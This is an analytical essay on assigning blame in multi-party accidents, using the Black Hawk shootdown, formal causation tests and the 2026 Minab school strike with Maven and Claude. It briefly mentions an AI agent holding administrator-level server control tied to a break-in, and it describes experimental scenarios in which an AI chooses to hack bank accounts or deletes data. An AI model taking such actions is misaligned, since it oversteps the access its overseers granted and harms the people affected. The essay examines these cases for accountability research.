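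Officials also told GAO that the fighters had no need to hurry, because they could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refueled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. The task force commander blamed the haste partly on rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later.

GAO concluded that these omissions would not have changed the board president's opinion but could have affected the disciplinary decisions. One reason is that the Air Force divided those decisions between two commands. The command that investigated the AWACS officers gathered new testimony. But the pilots' wing commander, who investigated them and five task force officials, relied entirely on the board's report and interviews, so he was likely to miss anything the board had missed about the pilots.

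Of the 14 officers under investigation, one received nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no adverse action. The remaining officer, the AWACS senior director, was the only one court-martialed, and he was acquitted. The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but dropped the charges. The hearing officer thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the target. The lead pilot received a letter of reprimand.

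In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

The repairs covered far more than the errors of those five people. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the air tasking order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. An Air Force team made about 140 recommendations.

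### Would another investigator find the same faults?

The Air Force produced several accounts of the shootdown. The accident board described a chain of events that started with senior commanders. A task force of more than 120 people identified two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the F-15 pilots, and concluded that the incident did not indicate a larger Air Force problem. An official who knew the board's report and worked on the disciplinary investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes. They had different tasks, so comparing their findings isn't a clean test of whether investigators agree. But the board and the wingman's hearing officer disagreed even about the order of two radio calls.

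Researchers have tested agreement between analysts more directly with HFACS, a set of categories based on Reason's model. Its developers, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, reported good agreement, but Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found agreement too low to be dependable with an Australian military version. Differences in how the analysts were trained and how fine the categories were probably explain some of the gap.

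The choice of method also affects which faults an investigator finds. Every investigator has an accident model, an often unspoken understanding of how accidents happen (Dekker, *What is Your Accident Model?*). *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them were based on models of accidents as complex but linear chains of causes. It concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model's assumptions, and that those causes then become the problems people fix. This evidence comes from manuals, which experienced investigators may not follow closely. Still, someone who looked only for broken components would have found very little in the Black Hawk case, where nearly all the equipment worked.

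Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, affects every method. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

People also tend to judge the same conduct more harshly when its outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anesthesiologists cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percentage points. The doctors were experts in the work they were judging, so expertise does not give much protection against this bias.

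These findings partly support OpenAI's appeal to hindsight, but not for every signal it missed. An agent with administrator-level control of an internal server would probably have alarmed a reviewer who knew nothing about the later break-in. One way to check is to show outsiders the evidence in the order it arrived, without telling them the outcome.

### Deciding where to stop

Every cause has an earlier cause. The F-15 pilots in northern Iraq had little supervision, partly because the task force had no F-15 pilot on its staff. Its commander had asked for one several times, but the commander of the 17th Air Force said none could be spared. Shrinking defense budgets and a growing number of missions after the Cold War contributed to the AWACS crew's poor preparation. An investigator could trace the causes back to the fall of the Soviet Union, but that would not produce a useful recommendation.

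Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar explanation, or find something they know how to fix. These rules are practical, but each can distort the result. The first benefits organizations that keep poor records or withhold them, the second makes new kinds of failure hard to recognize, and the third favors causes within the investigator's own reach. Those with authority over an investigation can also limit it. The commander of the 17th Air Force, whose office had refused the request for an F-15 pilot, convened the disciplinary inquiry into the F-15 pilots and the task force's officers.

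Stopping the analysis too early is probably the more common mistake. *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) reported a survey of British industry in which only a small proportion of companies systematically addressed underlying causes. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators still want more rigorous analyses of these causes.

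Investigators can sensibly stop tracing faults at the highest level where someone had a realistic alternative and a change could still prevent a repeat. They should also record why they stopped there. For example, a map of the Hugging Face break-in should mark the training of OpenAI's agents as outside the scope of METR's inquiry, because readers could take a blank space to mean that investigators had looked there and found nothing wrong.

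## Testing which faults made a difference

A map of faults shows everything that went wrong, including things that may not have mattered, such as the Black Hawks' wrong identification code. To find out whether a fault mattered, an investigator has to ask what would have happened without it. Investigators can frame that question in several ways, which lead to different answers when faults overlap.

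The hospital example has four faults, one for each organization:

- A: Company A's system sent the child's weight with the wrong unit.
- B: Company B's model accepted a weight that is implausible for a three-year-old.
- C: Company C's interface hid the model's warning.
- D: Hospital D's pharmacist approved doses without reading warnings.

The overdose required both of the first two faults (A and B) and at least one of the last two (C or D), and any such combination was enough to cause it.

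### The but-for test

With the right unit, the model would have proposed the right dose. If it had rejected the implausible weight, it would have proposed no dose. Removing either A or B would have prevented the overdose, so both pass the but-for test. C and D fail it because either alone was enough to let the error through, which is known as overdetermination.

The but-for test can't be the whole answer. The hospital's check should have caught the bad dose but failed, and the test identifies no cause of that failure, even though correcting C and D together would have prevented the overdose. Each organization's excuse also depends on the other's misconduct. If the pharmacist had been careful, the hidden warning would have counted as a cause under the test, so Company C fares better under it when its customers are careless.

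Lawyers have discussed this problem since at least the 1930s. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so under the but-for test neither person caused the loss. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) collects several variants. In one, three people lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two could have moved it, but no one could have moved it alone, so under the test none of the three caused it to roll off.

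The variant most like the hospital case involves three firms that pour chemicals into a salmon pond. More than 75 units will kill the fish. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Only firm 1 passes the but-for test, although its 50 units would not have killed the fish on their own.

### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause need only be a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to earlier work by Hart and Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test, and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. To apply the test, an investigator looks for a group of faults that occurred and were together enough to produce the harm. If the group would no longer be enough without one of the faults, that fault is a cause.

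In the hospital case, faults A, B and C were together enough to cause the overdose. Without A the model would have received the right weight, without B it would have rejected the wrong one, and without C nothing in this group would have defeated the check. All three are therefore causes. The same reasoning applied to A, B and D shows that D is a cause too, so all four faults pass the test.

The but-for test gives a different answer because it always starts from the full set of four faults, in which C and D are each unnecessary. The NESS test also allows smaller sets. Ferey and Dehez point out that an unnecessary fault can still contribute.

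The test's weak point is the word "sufficient." The computer scientist Joseph Halpern shows this in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) with one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the smaller set was already sufficient, because Pamela dies either way. This objection matters little in the hospital case, where the formula determines which combinations are sufficient, but in a real investigation someone has to work that out first.

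NESS also tests only for causation. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from the questions of who is legally responsible and who finally pays. All four organizations could meet the test and still owe very different amounts.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, tried to remove the ambiguity by starting from an explicit model. The model lists variables, such as whether the interface hid the warning, and has equations for how each one depends on the others. In the 2005 version of their definition, a fault is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

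1. The fault and the harm both happened.
2. There is some change to the other facts under which the harm depends on the fault. With the fault present, the harm must still follow under that change, even if the investigator resets any of the events in between to what they actually were.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can cause a forest fire, but "dropping a match and sneezing" can't.

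A and B meet the second condition without any change to the other facts. For C, we suppose that the pharmacist reads warnings. The overdose then happens if the interface hides the warning but not if it displays it, so C is a cause. By the same reasoning, D is a cause if we suppose that the interface displays the warning. All four are causes, as they are under NESS.

The second half of condition 2 deals with cases like Pamela's. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but it never hit the bottle. Resetting "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its actual value, false, rules out his throw as a cause.

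*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the second condition. The investigator may now hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. A and B are still causes. C no longer qualifies alone, because that required imagining a careful pharmacist, and D fails for the same reason. But C and D together are a cause, since changing both prevents the overdose, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause." This is probably the most useful answer so far for an investigator, because it shows that the check failed for two reasons and that fixing only one would not have prevented the overdose.

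The result still depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose Hospital D's lawyer adds a variable for "the pharmacist ignored a displayed warning," which never happened because no warning was displayed. Holding that fact fixed makes the hidden warning a cause by itself and rules out the pharmacist's habit, just as Billy's throw was ruled out. But Company C's lawyer can add "the pharmacist looked for a warning and found none," which also never happened, and holding that fixed clears Company C. In the bottle example, only one rock hit the bottle, which showed whose throw was the cause. Here both faults are omissions, so no physical event distinguishes them. An investigator who adds both variables finds that C and D are both causes, which seems the fairest result.

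### Two measures of how much each fault mattered

The tests so far only sort faults into causes, parts of causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also measure how close each fault came to being decisive. They find the smallest number k of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on the fault. The fault's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the fault isn't a cause at all. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote was decisive, so each has degree 1. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each has degree 1/6.

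For A and B, k is 0 and the degree is 1. For C, one other fact has to change (the pharmacist must read warnings), so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same is true of D. The four degrees add up to 3 rather than 1, so they can't serve directly as shares of a bill.

Shares based on the Shapley value do add up to 1. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the profit from a joint venture, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains. To apply it to harm, we add the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and note which fault turns "no overdose" into "overdose". A fault's share is the fraction of orders in which it does so.

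Four faults can be added in 24 orders. Adding C triggers the failure only if A and B are already present and D is not. C must therefore come third and D last, with A and B before them in either order. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so C's share is 1/12. D's share is also 1/12, by the same reasoning. A and B are interchangeable, so they split the other 20 orders equally and get 10/24, or 5/12, each.

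A direct count for A gives the same answer. Adding A turns the outcome from harmless to harmful in the 6 orders that put it last and the 4 that put it third, after B and either C or D. In general, if adding a fault turns a set of s faults from harmless to harmful, that set adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to the fault's share, where n is the total number of faults. For C, the only such set is A and B, which adds 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12.

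| Fault | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong unit | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 | 5/12 |
| B: implausible weight accepted | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 | 5/12 |
| C: hidden warning | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| D: warnings unread | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/12 |

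Degree of responsibility and Shapley share differ in their ratios as well as their values. C has half of A's degree of responsibility but only a fifth of A's Shapley share. In the salmon pond, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for firm 1 and 1/6 for each of the other firms.

Supporters of the Shapley value argue that it is fair because it satisfies precise conditions. *MACIE* (2025), which uses it to explain the behavior of groups of software agents, lists conditions such as the shares adding up to the total and identical contributors getting equal shares. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) shows that only the Shapley value satisfies a certain set of such conditions when dividing a group's blame among its members.

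Calculating it can be difficult because it requires a verdict on every combination of faults. Four faults have 16 combinations, and the more than 130 mistakes that one official counted in the Black Hawk case would have over 10^39. *MACIE* avoids this by sampling combinations at random, but an investigator would still have to say what would have happened in each sampled combination.

### What happens when two companies merge

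Suppose Company B buys Company C before the accident. The model, the interface, the pharmacist and the overdose are the same, but there are now three organizations. If an investigator treats each as a single unit, the merged company commits either both of its faults or neither. The overdose then happens exactly when Company A and the merged company both commit their faults. The pharmacist's habit never changes the outcome, whatever order the organizations' faults are added in, so Hospital D's share falls to 0 and the other two get 1/2 each.

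The merged company gains nothing from this, because 5/12 + 1/12 was already 1/2. Hospital D escapes entirely, and Company A, which had no part in the merger, takes on the twelfth that Hospital D has lost. Other mergers have different effects:

| Who merges | Resulting Shapley shares |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A 5/12, B 5/12, C 1/12, D 1/12 |
| B and C | A 1/2, merged company 1/2, D 0 |
| C and D | A 1/3, B 1/3, merged organization 1/3 |
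| A and B | Merged company 2/3, C 1/6, D 1/6 |

C and D double their combined share by merging, from 1/6 to 1/3, while A and B reduce theirs from 5/6 to 2/3. Researchers who study voting power know this effect well. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) examines how players can gain influence by splitting into several players or merging into one.

The degree of responsibility has the same weakness. Halpern describes two voters, one with 8 votes and one with 3, who both back the winner. If neither can split their votes, only the first voter is a cause of the win. If they can, the second voter is also a cause, with degree 1/2.

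If the investigator calculates a share for each fault and then adds up the shares for each organization, Hospital D keeps its twelfth when B and C merge. But the result then depends on how finely the investigator divides the faults. Suppose Company B had accepted the weight because of two separate failures, either of which would have been harmless without the other. With five faults on the list, Company B's total rises from 5/12 to 3/5, and Company A's falls from 5/12 to 3/10. A company that keeps good records and cooperates fully will probably have more separate faults listed, and therefore a larger share. Shapley shares are a useful check on an investigator's intuitions, but their dependence on how faults are divided is a strong reason not to publish them as measurements of blame.

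### What the formulas leave out

The calculations assume that what would have happened is known. In the example, the pharmacist would certainly have ignored a displayed warning, but a real investigator would have to estimate the chance of that. If there were a 20 percent chance that the pharmacist would have noticed the warning, displaying it would have lowered the risk of an overdose from 100 to 80 percent. The hidden warning would then be a contributing factor under ICAO's definition but would fail a but-for test with a "more likely than not" standard. Its expected degree of responsibility would be 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a more general method for groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results.

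Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to account for what people knew. A person's "degree of blame" is their expected degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Because none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

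It is hard to decide whose beliefs to use. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect is blameless if judged by his own beliefs, but deserves a great deal of blame if judged by the beliefs he should have had. Company C might say it never imagined that a wrong weight would reach its screen, and a critic would answer that a warning is meant to catch unlikely errors.

Duties don't appear in the equations either. Suppose a patient goes untreated in a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom had the job of treating him. Treatment by any of them would have helped, so under Halpern's basic definition all 100 omissions are causes if the model includes them. He deals with this by ranking situations from more to less normal and ignoring changes that would make the world less normal than it was. Doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients, so the other 99 omissions no longer count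 as causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called the lack of such a ranking a serious defect in the original definition.

But "normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires or what people have agreed to do, and these can conflict. If pharmacists have a professional duty to read warnings, an investigator may imagine one who does, and the hidden warning then counts as a cause. If hardly anyone at Hospital D reads them, imagining a careful pharmacist makes the world statistically less normal, and the hidden warning might not count as a cause. Investigators who use this method should say which meaning they are using, since the choice can decide the result.

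The formulas also ignore how much work prevention takes. Writing a rule that rejects implausible weights might take a programmer a day, while getting every pharmacist to read every warning would take continual effort. Company B's share is 5/12 regardless of how much work the repair takes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework in which causality is only one of nine factors. The others include a person's role, knowledge and capability, and whether the outcome was foreseeable. The paper also notes the objection that Shapley shares may assign more blame for a failure to people who contribute more to the joint task.

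One response is to keep the Shapley calculation but weight the parties by their responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that this matches a two-step approach in American law, which divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. No formula supplies the weights, so they have to come from a judgment about the parties' conduct.

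### How people pick "the" cause

Investigators, jurors and journalists rarely calculate any of this. Halpern cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly follow 1/(k + 1), though later work found that people also consider how many different ways a fault could have become decisive. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on chains of events, which found that people also tend to choose the event closest to the harm as the cause and rate intended or foreseeable acts as more causal. Closeness matters much less if someone earlier in the chain broke a norm and the last person didn't.

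The hospital pharmacist was the last person in the chain and also broke a norm, so most people would probably assign the pharmacist far more blame than the Shapley share of 1/12.

Carro and Lagnado's five experiments used variations of a story in which an AI system and a user are involved in hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42.

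The second experiment had just over 50 people for each version of the story. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 62 and the user's was 82. Participants in this version thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user, so but-for reasoning can't explain the 20-point gap. People seem to have rated the AI lower because they saw it as following orders.

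People judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same action. In the third experiment, the AI gave the vague instruction and a human chose to hack. The human's causal rating was above 90, compared with 80 for an AI that had made the same choice.

The last two experiments resemble the merger problem. In one, the researchers added the AI's developer, which had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. This lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. In the other, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this division lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. The tool was rated 78, almost the same as the undivided AI.

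These comparisons are between people recruited for different experiments, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a company could probably make its customers look less responsible just by drawing its product as several boxes.

*Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) found a similar effect with a robot, though with only 12 people in each group. When the robot had a single identity, Ping, everyone attributed its mistakes to Ping. For two other groups, the same robot was presented as two characters, Ping and Pong. In a sorting task, 8 of the 12 people who saw the characters as sharing the robot's body blamed both, while 8 of the 12 who saw them as controlling it separately blamed Pong. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant in a second task.

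It isn't clear whether people generally blame the human or the machine more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two studies of driving. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made errors, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

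Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidental harms among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four scenarios, such as an AI deleting business data. Of the 190 jurors who answered factual questions well enough in both scenarios, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

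In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three parties, roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and cut the deployer's to 30.

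In 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Much of this was proportional rescaling, but in 27 percent of the answers where rescaling was possible, the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase. Listing "the AI" as a cause in a report without naming the organization behind it may therefore shift some of the blame to the people the AI harmed.

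The same experiment tested how well people turn their views into percentages. Jurors first said whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to. In the second round, when a juror's answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, the juror gave that party at least as large a share in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. When a juror's answers about two parties were identical, the juror gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance. So the jurors' rankings are much more reliable than their percentages.

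## Separating an AI error from bad data and weak human checks

"The AI got it wrong" can describe several faults. In the hospital example, Company B's model accepted an implausible weight for a three-year-old. If the specification required the model to reject such weights, Company B built it badly. If not, the model worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever decided what it should check. Company C may also have told Hospital D that the product catches wrong weights, which would have given the pharmacist some reason to check less. Blaming "the AI" hides these differences, and they determine which organization has to change something.

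### Five questions

An investigator can separate these faults by asking five questions:

1. Was the input wrong? Compare the data the system received with the facts at the time, and trace any error to where it entered.
2. Did the system handle that input as specified? This takes the specification, the logs and, for a trained model, repeated runs of the same version on the same input.
3. Was the specification adequate? A system can meet every requirement and still be unfit for the job, for example because nobody planned for a common kind of bad data.
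4. What had sellers and trainers told users the system would catch? Contracts, manuals and training slides are better evidence of this than anyone's memory after the accident.
5. Did reviewers have the time and information to disagree? A person who sees only the machine's conclusion can approve it but can't really check it.

Finding a wrong input doesn't rule out a fault in the system, because the answers to the other questions may reveal further faults. The second question is often the hardest to answer for a trained model, since nobody writes down everything it should do. The developer's test results and public claims may be the closest thing to a specification.

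The questions can also miss a less direct effect. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it introduces no mistake of its own. To test for this, an investigator can ask what the same people would have done with the same bad data and their older tools.

### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The provincial governor put the time at 10:45 a.m., an hour into the operation (Amnesty International UK, *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*). The school had once been part of the adjacent Revolutionary Guard compound (Boothby 2026, introduction, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*). The compound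 came under attack at about the same time.

Counts of the dead differ:

- A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children.
- Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children at 123.
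- Some earlier totals were higher. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, wrote in March of more than 165 deaths, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, wrote in May of over 170.

Amnesty couldn't speak directly to witnesses or families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet. Such obstacles may explain some of the differences.

Several organizations had a part in the targeting. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, was the deployer. The software company Palantir integrated the targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic developed Claude, the language model inside it. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main target database, so it was a data supplier, though it belongs to the same department as Central Command.

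Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no publication before the midterm elections on November 3. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

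On November 26, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

Most of what the public knows about the causes is therefore unofficial:

| Standing | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Official | Central Command's leaders used AI tools in the campaign. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. |
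| From unnamed officials, or second-hand accounts of the inquiry | US forces carried out the strike. Outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Maven contributed to it. |
| Not publicly established | Whether anyone requested the optional checks, what Maven displayed about the age of its data, and what Claude contributed, if anything. |

### The data

The evidence is strongest on the first question. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility and never corrected the entry after the building became a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. These details come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to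 pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The government therefore already knew about weaknesses in the system where the analyst's note was lost.

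The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes. Orenstein writes that the site hadn't been a military facility for a decade. If these dates are right, even the old pictures may have shown a school. The more serious fault would then be the outdated label in the database, and newer pictures might not have helped unless someone used them to correct the label.

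Press reports citing US officials also mention "ignored warnings," as O'Connor notes. If this refers to the 2019 note, "ignored" is the wrong word, because the people approving the strike never received it. The loss of a warning suggests that responsibility lies with whoever left the databases unconnected. Much more of the responsibility would fall on a reviewer who had read a warning and dismissed it.

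### The software

Military staff use Maven to gather intelligence, choose targets and assign weapons on one screen. Its computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, and people are supposed to check those labels. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Claude summarizes documents, among other tasks.

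Some of these functions probably had little to do with the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound would have been a "deliberate target," which planners select in advance. It was likely on a list the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and it didn't need a vision model to find a building already on its list.

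According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. "Recommended" could mean that the software proposed a new target, moved an existing one up the list, or simply presented it for approval. Only the first would be close to an AI mistaking a school for a military base. Logs of when the site entered Maven and how its ranking changed should show which of these happened.

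O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. The officials seem to have been speaking about the war in general, and their statement addresses only the second question. On the third question, the case against the specification is fairly strong. In the mid-2010s, some US target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so anyone building a system on such data should have expected stale entries. Software can easily flag an entry that nobody has confirmed for five years, if the database records when it was last confirmed.

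The Pentagon would share the blame for such an omission. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for protecting civilians because armed forces rarely ask for them.

The military could use computer vision to compare satellite images for changes, which might have caught the mistake. Reviewers would normally request this comparison when they noticed something odd, but Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had done so. This check was weak because reviewers had to suspect a problem before they could get the evidence that would have alerted them to it.

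Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This suggests more automatic checking was possible, though the need for it may seem more obvious in hindsight than it was in February.

### What the users expected

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. The company's case is stronger if someone else was responsible for keeping the data accurate. But if Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale data, while Palantir thought checking the data was the military's job, both could be sincere and nobody would check the dates.

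The contract and the training materials would show which expectation was reasonable. If Palantir, the integrator, promised such a check, it failed to deliver it or misdescribed its product. If the documents made clear that Maven did no such check, the deployer failed to train its staff. If they didn't cover the subject, the fault lies in how the two organizations divided the work, and a report should name both.

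The product's description could also mislead users. In unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed, Palantir describes Maven's interfaces as sharing "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace." That may be accurate for a drone feed, but a target entry on the same map can be years old. Unless the display shows each item's age, a user could reasonably assume that everything on a live map is current. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, would strengthen that assumption. It was also a concern with the Patriot crews of 2003.

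### The reviewers

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. When fewer people handle more targets, they have less time for each one.

Human reviewers normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 people had reviewed 1,000 targets over two days in 12-hour shifts, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. Central Command's staffing may have been very different, so an investigator would need the real figures.

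However, a lack of time explains only why the last check failed. The F-15 pilots over Iraq had three or four seconds to look at the Black Hawks, but US intelligence had years to correct the entry for this building, and several reviews before the war failed to do so.

Poor information was the bigger problem. Reviewers with the outdated file and no older images to compare with current ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Better evidence was easy to find elsewhere. Albergotti notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

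US targeting doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used this process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. This comment is evidence of good practice, but it doesn't establish what Central Command did.

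Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the same newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

The Pentagon had recently weakened another check. A program launched in 2022 called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year.

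They were speaking about US operations generally, but finding a school with a public listing is the kind of task the program was meant for. The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reduced civilian-harm staffing as one contributing factor, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026).

### Claude, the analysts or Maven?

Early suspicion fell on Claude. The US military had reportedly used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS gives a similar number for the targets the whole Maven platform helped to strike, so someone may have attributed the platform's output to Claude, one of its components. Neither account links Claude to the choice of the school.

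Semafor's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed people instead. In an account Albergotti published less than three weeks after the strike, they argued persuasively that human analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them properly. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, but that general claim doesn't establish what Maven did. Their account also doesn't rule out that Maven affected how carefully people checked. The same article warns that reviewers may give in to pressure to approve targets without enough time to vet them.

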